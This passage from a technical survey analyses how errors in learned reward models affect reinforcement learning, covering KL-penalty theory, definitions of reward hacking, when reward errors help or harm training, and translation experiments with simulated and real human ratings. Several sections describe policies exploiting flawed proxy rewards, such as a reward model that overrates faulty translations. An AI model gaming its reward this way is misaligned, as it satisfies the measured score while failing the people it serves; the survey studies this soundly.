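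A KL penalty does work if the error $X$ has a light tail and is independent of the true reward $V$. The factor $e^{U/\beta}$ in the optimum then splits into $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, so the true reward has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward model. If $V$ has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. However, the error increases the KL divergence needed for a given gain in true reward. For example, if $V$ and $X$ both follow a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, then at $\beta=0.5$ the mean true reward rises by 2 and the KL divergence is 4. Without the error, the same gain would need a KL divergence of only 2.

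The theorem requires the error to be independent of $V$, although its formal statement leaves this out. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which $V$ is standard normal and the error averages zero for every value of $V$. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from outputs of middling quality with large errors, so selecting for the proxy cannot push the mean of $V$ above 1. (Their footnote gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because within the middle range a higher $V$ still makes a high total more likely.) The three-output example also fails because its error depends on the true reward. Its rewards are bounded, so they have no heavy tail, but the output with the lowest true reward has the large error.

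Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, but the larger model's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores and found none that a policy could exploit at a low KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the mean reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

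Kwa and colleagues conclude that dependence between error and quality probably explains the over-optimisation others have measured. Their theorem on heavy tails proves only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, and they think ordinary training with a fixed $\beta$ would more likely reach a different policy. Verifiers avoid the heavy-tail problem because their rewards are bounded.

### Which errors a policy can exploit

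Heavy tails are an extreme case. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) asks more generally whether any imperfect proxy is completely safe to optimise. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If no such switch exists, raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

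Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner, so it is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner, so it is not hackable even though it ignores the kitchen.

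This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, while another cleans only the attic, half the time. The first has an expected true reward of 1 and an expected proxy reward of 0. The second has 0.5 for both, so it scores higher on the proxy although its true reward is lower. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, provided neither reward gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in more than scale.

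Text generators are random policies, and for them a proxy can rank every output correctly and still fail the condition. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that always produces the middle output has a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.5. A policy that produces the best output 55 per cent of the time and the worst one otherwise has 0.55 for both, so it is better on the true reward but worse on the proxy. If a generator can give its outputs any probabilities, the only informative proxies that meet the condition have the form $\hat r=a+br$ with $b>0$. A verifier with the same error rates on every answer and a positive $J$ has this form on average, since its mean reward is $\text{FP}+J\,r$.

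A hackable proxy may still cause little harm. In the last example the loss is only 0.05, and training might never move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore use a definition closer to practice. They call a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and notes that it is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The three-output example is hackable by this definition too. The correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.69 under the starting policy. It is −0.85 under the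 optimum for $\beta=0.25$, because that policy mostly produces flawed outputs with a high proxy reward.

### Low error on the training data

Developers usually check a reward model on outputs that resemble its training data. In the three-output example, the reward model does well on outputs from the starting policy. Its mean squared error is 0.04, and it correctly ranks 95 per cent of pairs in which the two outputs differ. But the policy that maximises its reward produces only the flawed output.

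Making the flawed output rarer reduces the test error much more than it improves the policy. If the output's starting probability is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the mean squared error falls by a factor of 100, to 0.0004, but the value of $\beta$ at which the flawed output overtakes the good one falls only from 0.29 to 0.125. This is because the error is proportional to the starting probability, while the KL penalty depends on its logarithm.

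Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) state in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one.

A sufficiently low mean squared error gives some protection, because if the error is $m$ and an output makes up a share $p$ of the data, the error on that output cannot exceed $\sqrt{m/p}$. But the bound is too loose to be useful for rare outputs. With $m=0.0004$, it limits the error to 0.02 for an output with $p=1$, but only to 2 for one with $p=0.0001$. Most outputs a text generator can produce are far rarer than that, and a reward model's training data contain no examples of them.

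### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Training would reach the optimum only if it ran long enough. Real runs stop earlier, so it also matters how quickly the policy moves towards good and bad outputs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the reward model's accuracy alone does not determine this speed. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy produces, the reward has low variance and the policy learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks those outputs perfectly.

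The reason is a limit on the size of the gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V\rVert\le\sqrt{\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\hat r(y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\rVert^2\big]}$$

In the translation example, a reward model that scores the two translations 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them correctly, but the gradient is 0.005, a tenth of the gradient under the true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. At the same learning rate, the policy initially improves a tenth as fast. A less accurate model with larger differences between its scores could raise the true reward sooner.

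GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the size of the update but also magnifies noise. The variance also depends on the policy, so a weak generator may learn quickly from a reward model that mainly separates grammatical from ungrammatical text, while a fluent one may learn almost nothing from it.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examined which individual errors change the course of training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Their theory covers a single input with a finite number of outputs. Each output $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability, is the inner product $\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle$. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward in very small steps, with no KL penalty.

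Their first proposition gives the speed at which the logit of $y$ changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle=\pi(y)A(y)\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

$A(y)$ is the proxy reward of $y$ minus the policy's mean proxy reward. The sum describes how updates for other outputs affect $y$ when their features are similar. If all feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the sum is zero and only $\pi(y)A(y)$ remains.

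The mean proxy reward never falls during this kind of training, so an output that scores below the initial mean keeps a negative advantage, which lowers its logit. For example, if the mean is 0, scoring a bad translation −1 instead of −0.5 makes little difference. Shang and colleagues call such errors benign. An error of this kind is not benign if the output is in fact the best one or if its features closely resemble those of highly rewarded outputs.

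The factor $\pi(y)$ also means that rare outputs have little influence at first. In the three-output example, the flawed output has four times the advantage of the good one, but with one separate logit per output, the good output's logit initially rises more than seven times as fast. The second proposition turns this into a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set of outputs, by at most $\Delta$, and no feature vector is longer than $B$. Two policies that start from the same parameters, one trained on the proxy and one on the true reward, then assign probabilities to any set of outputs that differ by at most $\epsilon$ up to time $T$, provided the initial probability of the wrongly scored outputs is no more than

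$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

The limit shrinks very fast with training time. For $\Delta=2$, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it is about 5 in a million at $T=1$ and 2 in 10 billion at $T=2$. The result is therefore consistent with the formula for the KL optimum, in which a rare output with a high enough proxy reward can eventually dominate.

The main theorem concerns mediocre outputs, which are better than the policy's average but worse than the best output. In one of the simulations by Shang and colleagues, the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad ones each have a reward of −1 and a combined probability of 0.45. The mean reward is 0, so the mediocre output's logit initially rises at a rate of $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ and the best output's at only 0.05. The policy soon produces the mediocre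 output almost every time. The rewards then vary little, so the gradient is tiny and training stalls.

Suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well. The mean reward is then −0.9, the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.095, and the mediocre output's logit falls. The policy moves straight to the best output, so the error is beneficial. Training is faster with the wrong reward even though its initial variance is only 0.19, compared with 0.82 for the correct one. Training on the correct reward is slower because its variance collapses later, which cannot be seen from the initial variance that Razin and colleagues studied.

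By the theorem, this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best output is rare enough at the start. If $p$ is its initial probability, training on the correct reward takes at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$, and training on the wrong one takes at most a constant times $p^{-1}$. The ratio of these bounds grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, so, constants aside, making the best output a million times rarer increases the ratio by a factor of less than 3. The proof also assumes orthogonal feature vectors and an initial policy that produces the mediocre output roughly 90 per cent of the time or more.

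If the features of the best and the mediocre output point in partly opposite directions, the delay is even longer. If the features are very similar, a low reward for the mediocre output can also keep the probability of the best one low and prevent the policy from ever reaching it. This might happen when the mediocre output is a translation that is correct except for one word.

An error in the proxy reward can harm training even when the best output still has the highest score. If a bad output gets a middling proxy reward and is common at the start of training, the policy can get stuck on it.

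In the three-output example, the stall temporarily helps, because the proxy scores the good output as mediocre and the flawed output as best. When the equation for the logits is solved numerically without a KL penalty, the true reward climbs above 0.95 and stays there for several times as long as the climb took. The policy then shifts to the flawed output, and the true reward falls to zero.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on language models by adding two instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave partial credit of 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start of training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on the partial reward could end up learning only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned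 both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. For other pairs of instructions, partial rewards worked well even though one instruction was much easier at the start.

The theory also suggests a better way to test reward models. The usual measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred output the highest score. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse outputs score below the policy's mean proxy reward, since training should not make those outputs more likely. Another variant gives more weight to outputs that the policy is likely to produce.

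Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model in place of the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some cases. Weighting by probability did not consistently improve the predictions. The predictions were much worse when they measured accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench2 instead of on the training prompts.

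The effect of a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model from the InternLM2 family depended heavily on the policy. The model ranked 83 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 78 per cent for RM-Gemma-2B. But when the smallest Llama model was the policy, training with RM-Gemma-2B raised the true reward by 0.40, while training with the InternLM2 model lowered it by 1.95. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this drop, as it placed the InternLM2 model in the middle of the 13 reward models. On OLMo-2-1B, a policy of similar size, the InternLM2 model produced the largest gain of all.

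## Star ratings of translations, simulated and real

In theory, zero-mean noise in the reward slows training without changing its average direction. Translation researchers tested this with simulated star ratings in 2017 and published results with ratings from real people in 2018. The simulated noise reduced the gains but did not eliminate them. Star ratings from eBay customers led to no improvement, while ratings from a small group of students worked almost as well as error-free scores.

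### One rating per sentence

A user of a translation service sees one translation of a sentence and can rate only that one. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. It contains less information than the groups of scored outputs that GRPO compares.

In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017), Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler studied how much a neural translation system can learn from bandit feedback that contains no errors. They trained a French–English system on European Parliament proceedings, then adapted it to news commentary and TED talks. For each new sentence, the system sampled one translation, and a program scored it against a hidden reference translation using a metric related to BLEU. The best gains were 2.89 BLEU points on news and 5.18 on talks without a baseline, and 4.08 and 5.89 with the average of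 past rewards as a baseline. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) describes a competition on online shopping texts, in which systems that learned from simulated ratings could also beat systems that stayed fixed.

Real ratings are less tidy than these scores, so Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, distorted the scores to resemble human ratings. They first trained recurrent networks by imitation on TED talks, using 186,000 German–English and 190,000 Chinese–English sentence pairs. Each network then made a single pass over about 166,000 source sentences, sampling one translation per sentence and receiving one score for each translation. The undistorted score $s$ was smoothed sentence-level BLEU, which stood in for an expert's judgement.

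Their learning method is called advantage actor-critic. A second network, the critic, reads the source sentence and the words translated so far and predicts the final score. If $b_\omega(x,y_{<t})$ is this prediction and $\hat s$ the score that the system receives, the update is

$$\hat g=\sum_t\big[\hat s-b_\omega(x,y_{<t})\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This is REINFORCE with a separate baseline for every word. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the scores. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Bahdanau and colleagues' critic but could not get reasonable results. That critic used the reference translation and partial scores after each word, which a person rating a finished translation doesn't supply.

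With undistorted scores, one pass raised the average sentence BLEU of the sampled translations by 2.82 points for German (from 38.26) and by 1.08 for Chinese (from 32.79). More than 95 per cent of the sentences had already appeared in the imitation data, so these gains are mostly on familiar text. On unseen test sentences, BLEU rose by 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese. A pass of ordinary imitation over the same sentences, with reference translations, raised BLEU by 1.48 and 1.18 points.

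### Three ways to distort a score

The first distortion rounds the score to a scale with $g+1$ values, as a row of stars does:

$$\hat s=\frac{\text{round}(g\,s)}{g}$$

The second adds normally distributed noise whose size depends on the score:

$$\hat s\sim\mathcal N\big(s,\ \lambda\,\sigma(s)^2\big),\qquad \sigma(s)=\begin{cases}0.64\,s-0.02 & s<50\\ 67-0.67\,s & s\ge 50\end{cases}$$

Scores here run from 0 to 100. Nguyen and colleagues fitted $\sigma(s)$ to crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations, so $\lambda=1$ reproduces the human variance. People disagreed most about middling translations. At a score of 38, close to the German system's average, a single simulated rating has a standard deviation of about 24 points, more than eight times the gain from the whole pass.

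The third distortion makes the rater harsh or generous. With scores between 0 and 1,

$$\hat s=s^{\rho}$$

and $\rho>1$ gives a harsh rater, $\rho<1$ a generous one. For $\rho=4$ a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008, and for $\rho=0.25$ it becomes 0.74.

| Distortion | Strength | Effect on the gain in sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Six or more values | None |
| Rounding | Two values | Smaller, but still at least 1 point |
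| Noise | Up to about 20% of human variance | None |
| Noise | Human variance | About 30% smaller |
| Noise | Two to five times human variance | Shrinks quickly but stays positive |
| Skew | Most values of $\rho$ | At most 10% smaller |
| Skew | Very harsh ($\rho=4$) | Up to 35% smaller (Chinese) |

The harm from noise agrees with the theory, since a single pass supplies only a fixed number of ratings to average over. Harsh raters did much damage only at the extreme setting because of the shape of their rating curve. At $\rho=4$, a small improvement to a translation that scores 0.8 raises the rating 19 times as much as the same improvement at 0.3, so training concentrates on sentences that the system already translates well.

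Researchers have read the 30 per cent loss in opposite ways. Nguyen and colleagues call their method robust and write in their introduction that realistic noise does not significantly degrade the results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) cites the same simulations to illustrate how badly translation systems can handle human-level noise.

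### What the simulated raters leave out

All three distortions depend only on $s$. Two translations with the same BLEU score therefore get the same average rating, whatever their length, subject or wording. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real noise probably depends on the input. This matters most if the average error, and not just the variance, depends on the translation.

The simulated noise excludes this possibility because of how they fitted it. They treated the mean of the crowd workers' ratings as the truth and measured how far individual ratings scattered around it, so any mistake that most raters share becomes part of the truth. The crowd workers could also see a reference translation, unlike users of a translation service. The formula also lets noisy ratings fall below 0 or above 100, which a real rating scale does not allow.

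The simulated raters scored translations that the system had just sampled, whereas companies prefer to show customers the most probable translation, store the ratings and train later.

### Ratings from eBay customers

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) uses stored ratings from eBay, which translated English product titles into Spanish. Customers who moved the mouse over a title saw the English original and a prompt to rate the translation out of five stars. eBay did not explain what each number of stars meant. The data contain 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, and 58 per cent averaged five stars.

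To find out what the stars measured, three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of −0.05 with the customers' ratings. But the annotators also agreed little with each other, so even flawless customer ratings would not have matched theirs closely. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.12. Three other annotators judged whether each of 2,000 customer ratings was reasonable. Their kappa was 0.45, and the majority accepted 42.3 per cent of the ratings, tending to accept high ones and reject low ones. For example, customers gave the title of a packet of bean seeds an average of 1.0, while the expert average was 4.66.

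Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that customers may have rated the product, its picture or the whole purchase rather than the translation, and that some may have rated maliciously, either of which would cause systematic errors.

### Training on stored ratings

A system that trains on another system's outputs learns off-policy. The standard correction gives each stored output the weight $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, where $\mu$ is the probability with which the old system produced it. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, point out that this fails for commercial translation. A system that always shows its most probable translation has $\mu=1$ for that translation and $\mu=0$ for all others, and no weighting can recover ratings that nobody gave. What remains is an objective called deterministic propensity matching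 (DPM):

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat s_i\,\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that a policy can maximise this objective by giving every logged translation with a positive reward a probability of 1. Training therefore raises the probability of both a translation that scored 0.2 and one that scored 0.9. Dividing the objective by the total probability of the logged translations makes training lower the probability of the poor ones. But that probability may go to translations outside the log that are even worse. Doubly controlled estimation (DC) therefore adds a reward model that scores translations outside the log.

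Subtracting the average reward also helps. This doesn't change the expected gradient in REINFORCE, but when training uses one fixed translation per sentence, it makes below-average translations less likely instead of more likely.

In their eBay experiments, Kreutzer and colleagues applied all these remedies to a system that had not been trained on product titles and had a BLEU of 28.38 on 1,000 test titles. DPM scored 28.19 with the star ratings, and the same when they shuffled the ratings at random among the translations. DC scored 28.41, but its translation edit rate, which measures how much editing would turn the output into the reference, worsened from 57.58 to 64.25.

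The reward model in DC predicted star ratings poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.10 on ratings it had not seen, compared with 0.87 for a similar model trained to predict BLEU. Yet DC training raised the predicted customer rating by 1.49 points from 53.93. The reward model greatly overestimated translations with serious faults, so the policy could raise its predicted rating without translating any better.

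The stored translations were useful even though their ratings were not. Kreutzer and colleagues treated them as reference translations and trained the system with a mixture of imitation and a BLEU reward. This gave a BLEU of 34.47 with all the translations, 34.35 with only the five-star ones, and 34.16 with a random selection of the same size. These differences are not statistically significant. The gain of about six points came from training on product titles translated by eBay's own system.

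### Feedback from searches

eBay also had a less direct source of feedback. When a customer searches in Spanish, the site translates the query, finds matching products and shows their titles in Spanish. A click suggests that the title fits what the customer wanted. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 clicked titles with their queries and rewarded each word in a translation that also occurred in the query, allowing for small differences in spelling.

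A policy could exploit this reward by producing nothing except the words of the query. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore combined it with imitation of the stored translations. The resulting system had a BLEU of 34.52, compared with 34.39 for one that trained on the same titles without the query reward. The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 63.2 to 68.1 per cent. (The original system had 46.0 per cent.)

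The search feedback thus accounts for 0.13 of the 6.14 BLEU points gained over the original system. It mainly increased the match with customers' queries, which is almost the same as the reward. Some of these matches were real improvements, such as choosing the same Spanish word for "drill" as the reference. But when translating a title for shoe boxes, the system picked up "para" ("for") from the query and left out "women".

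### Stars or choices between two translations

The eBay results did not show whether careful raters would do better. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked university students fluent in German and English to judge 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. The translations were grouped into 400 pairs, and the two in each pair were similar in length but different in quality. One group of 16 students rated single translations on a five-point scale, while another 14 chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice to measure each student's consistency.

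The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha=1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, scores standardised for each rater | 0.28 | – |
| Within one rater, on repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
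| Between raters, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Standardising subtracts each rater's average and divides by that rater's standard deviation, which corrects for habits such as never giving five stars. Pairwise choices cannot be corrected this way. The students found pairwise choices slightly easier, rating them 5.7 on average on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), compared with 4.8 for the five-point scale. They had trouble choosing when the two translations were similar or similarly bad.

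In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues use the figures 0.51 and 0.39 to argue that people do not judge translations more reliably by comparing them in pairs than by giving them star ratings. The figures support that claim, but they are weak evidence that star ratings are more reliable, because they compare the most consistent half of one group of raters with about a third of another. Among all raters, the two methods are about equally reliable.

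The difference was clearer when Kreutzer and colleagues trained reward models on the judgements and compared the predicted rewards with the translation edit rate on 1,314 other translations. The rank correlations were negative, because a higher edit rate means a worse translation. Their size was 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on choices. Keeping only the most consistent raters raised the first figure to 0.23 and left the second at 0.13. A model trained on error-free BLEU scores for the same translations reached only 0.26, so the small number of examples limited the reward model more than the raters' mistakes did.

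The starting translation system had a BLEU of 27.0 on the talks. Training it directly on the 800 stored ratings raised this to 27.5. REINFORCE raised it to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and to 27.8 with the one trained on pairwise choices. During REINFORCE training, the researchers sampled translations close to the most probable one so the policy would not produce text for which the reward model had no training data.

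To keep the reward models from overfitting, Kreutzer and colleagues supplemented the 800 translations rated by students with 90,000 translations of other texts, scored by BLEU. About 80 per cent of the training batches came from this extra material. The main results do not include a reward model trained only on it, so it is uncertain how much of these gains came from the students' ratings.

### Why the simulation and the field disagree

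The difference depends more on whether the average rating rises with quality than on the number of ratings, since eBay's 148,000 are close to the roughly 166,000 in each simulation. In the simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, the average always rises with quality, even at five times the human variance, so every additional rating helps. The eBay stars showed no sign of rising with quality, since they did not correlate with expert ratings and shuffling them made no difference to training. Such ratings resemble a verifier with a $J$ of 0, and collecting more of them would not help.

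Training from a log is another possible explanation, since the simulated system learned from its own samples and the eBay system did not. Kreutzer and colleagues ran comparisons with error-free feedback, meaning scores computed from reference translations, in both of their 2018 studies, so the two causes can be roughly separated. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Feedback | eBay titles | TED talks |
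|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 | 27.0 |
| Error-free, on the system's own samples | 31.78 | 32.5 |
| Error-free, from a log | 30.19 | 27.5 |
| Error-free, from a log, with a reward model | 31.11 | 28.2 |
| Human, from a log | 28.19 | 27.5 |
| Human, from a log, with a reward model | 28.41 | 28.1 |

On the eBay titles, training on a log instead of fresh samples lowers the score by 1.59 points with DPM and 0.67 with DC, which uses a reward model. Replacing error-free scores with customers' stars lowers it by another 2.00 and 2.70 points, respectively. By this count, the log accounts for 44 per cent of the shortfall with DPM and 20 per cent with DC. Shuffling the error-free scores reduced DPM's result from 30.19 to 28.20, so the method can learn from a log when the ratings are informative.

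On the talks, training with the students' ratings worked almost as well as training with error-free scores. Most of the loss there comes from replacing unlimited feedback with a log of 800 scored translations. The students' ratings also had an advantage over eBay's because each reward was an average over several raters. Most eBay titles had a single rating, and a mistake in a logged rating is repeated every time training reuses it.

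The error-free and star-rating runs on eBay titles differed in more than their rewards. In the error-free runs, the log contained the starting system's own translations, while customers had rated those of eBay's production system. The learning rate for DC was 0.002 in the error-free runs and a thousand times lower with the star ratings. On French–English news, DPM gained nothing from a log with error-free scores (27.54, compared with 27.55 at the start), while DC reached 28.20, slightly more than the 28.02 from fresh samples. For older, phrase-based translation systems, Lawrence and colleagues report that training on a log of only the most probable translations gained 2.02 points on German–English talks, compared with 2.09 for a log of sampled translations.

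Rating errors and logging can also make each other worse, and the comparison with error-free scores cannot show this. Suppose customers dislike a product and take two stars off any translation of its title. If the system samples several translations over time, they all lose two stars, so the error cancels out, as a baseline would. But a log contains only one translation of the title. If that translation deserves four stars, it gets two, which is below the average for all titles, so training makes it less likely.

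## Control experiments with constant and random rewards

When Kreutzer and colleagues shuffled the eBay star ratings among the translations, training gave the same BLEU score as with the original ratings. Shuffling is a control because it removes the link between reward and quality but leaves the rest of training unchanged. Other controls give every output the same reward or draw each reward at random. If a policy improves as much under a control as under the real reward, the content of the reward did not cause the improvement.

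### The peakiness effect

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) ran a constant-reward control on German–English translation. Their system had a BLEU of 30.31 after imitation training. REINFORCE raised this to 30.73 with a BLEU reward and to 30.72 with a reward of 1 for every output. They suspected that both gains came at least partly from a peakiness effect, in which training makes already likely tokens (words or word fragments) more likely, whatever the reward.

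A constant reward should have no effect on average, because it drops out of the expected gradient just as a baseline does, but individual updates can still change the policy. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens, gives the more likely one a probability of 0.9, and has the logit difference as its only parameter. With a constant reward of 1 and no baseline, sampling the more likely token moves the parameter by +0.1 times the learning rate, and sampling the other moves it by −0.9 times the learning rate. The average is $0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$, but nine in ten updates favour the more likely token. When a translation system is trained, the same source sentence and partial translation rarely occur together more than a few times, so in most contexts the large opposite update never happens. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, would also shrink the rare large update more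 than the frequent small ones.

Choshen and colleagues measured peakiness by entropy, which is zero when a policy always picks the same token and high when it spreads probability over many tokens. In 10,000 simulated token choices, one step with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In the real translation system, training with the BLEU reward lowered it from 3.45 to 2.82.

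Choshen and colleagues also simulated how long REINFORCE takes to make the right token the most likely one. They took the starting distributions, each over 30,715 tokens, from a trained translation system. The target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start earned 1 (except the target, if it was among them), and all others earned 0. Within 100,000 steps, the target became the most likely token only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, which is roughly the length they estimate for a full training run. In the real system, the target started fourth or lower in about half of the contexts where it was not already first.

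These rewards had no noise, so the slowness comes from the starting policy. The simulation is also an example of the stall that Shang and colleagues later analysed, because several common tokens earn a middling reward.

### Minimum risk training

Many translation researchers used a relative of REINFORCE called minimum risk training. It samples a small set $S$ of outputs, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the set, and maximises the average reward under the rescaled probabilities:

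$$\tilde R=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,r(y),\qquad Q(y)=\frac{P(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{z\in S}P(z)^\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly $Q$ favours the likelier outputs. Choshen and colleagues call the method contrastive because one sampled output can gain weight only if another loses weight. They prove by example that the method does not maximise the expected reward.

The example has three outputs and one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5:

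| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is $0.5+0.5\theta-\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta=0.25$. With samples of two outputs and $\alpha=1$, the average minimum-risk update at that point is about +0.05 instead of zero, so training moves past it and settles at $\theta\approx0.295$. This happens because the gradient of $\tilde R$ leaves out the effect of $\theta$ on which sets are sampled.

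The proof is sound, but the loss in the example is small. The expected reward is 0.5605 at the wrong parameter value and 0.5625 at the right one. Choshen and colleagues note that a different parametrisation could put the two values arbitrarily far apart, but the policy at each would be the same, and so would the loss in reward.

### The reply from a new domain

Choshen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the same text they had used for imitation training, which left little to learn. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, therefore compared two systems, both trained with a BLEU reward on German–English TED talks. One had already learned from such talks by imitation, while the other had learned from a different corpus and had to adapt. The table gives average BLEU over three runs when the system always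 chooses the most likely next token.

| Training | BLEU, old domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in the likeliest token's probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 33.49 | 19.74 | – |
| Constant reward | 33.53 | 19.74 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 33.84 | 22.34 | 89% |
| BLEU reward with average as baseline | 34.20 | 24.31 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.52 | 26.98 | 104% |
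| Imitation of reference translations | – | 28.25 | 25% |

In the new domain, the constant reward made the policy peakier than any other method and improved nothing. Imitation raised peakiness least but improved BLEU most. In the old domain, Kiegeland and Kreutzer also sampled at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. The probability of the most likely token then rose by 17 per cent instead of 25, but BLEU was practically the same (33.88 and 33.84). Peakiness therefore can't account for the BLEU gains.

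Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that a constant reward made the translations worse at the learning rate used in the other runs. All three constant-reward runs at that rate scored exactly 19.74, probably because the evaluation fell back on the starting system. With a tenth of the learning rate, the constant reward gained only 0.09 points on average, so it did not help there either.

Several of the earlier claims still hold. Policy-gradient training makes translation policies peakier, and it improves results in the old domain by at most about one point, or about half a point when the system searches among five candidates. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also agree that all these methods would fail from a random starting policy, because it would never sample a translation worth rewarding. The proof about minimum risk training also still holds, although in practice the method came closest to imitation.

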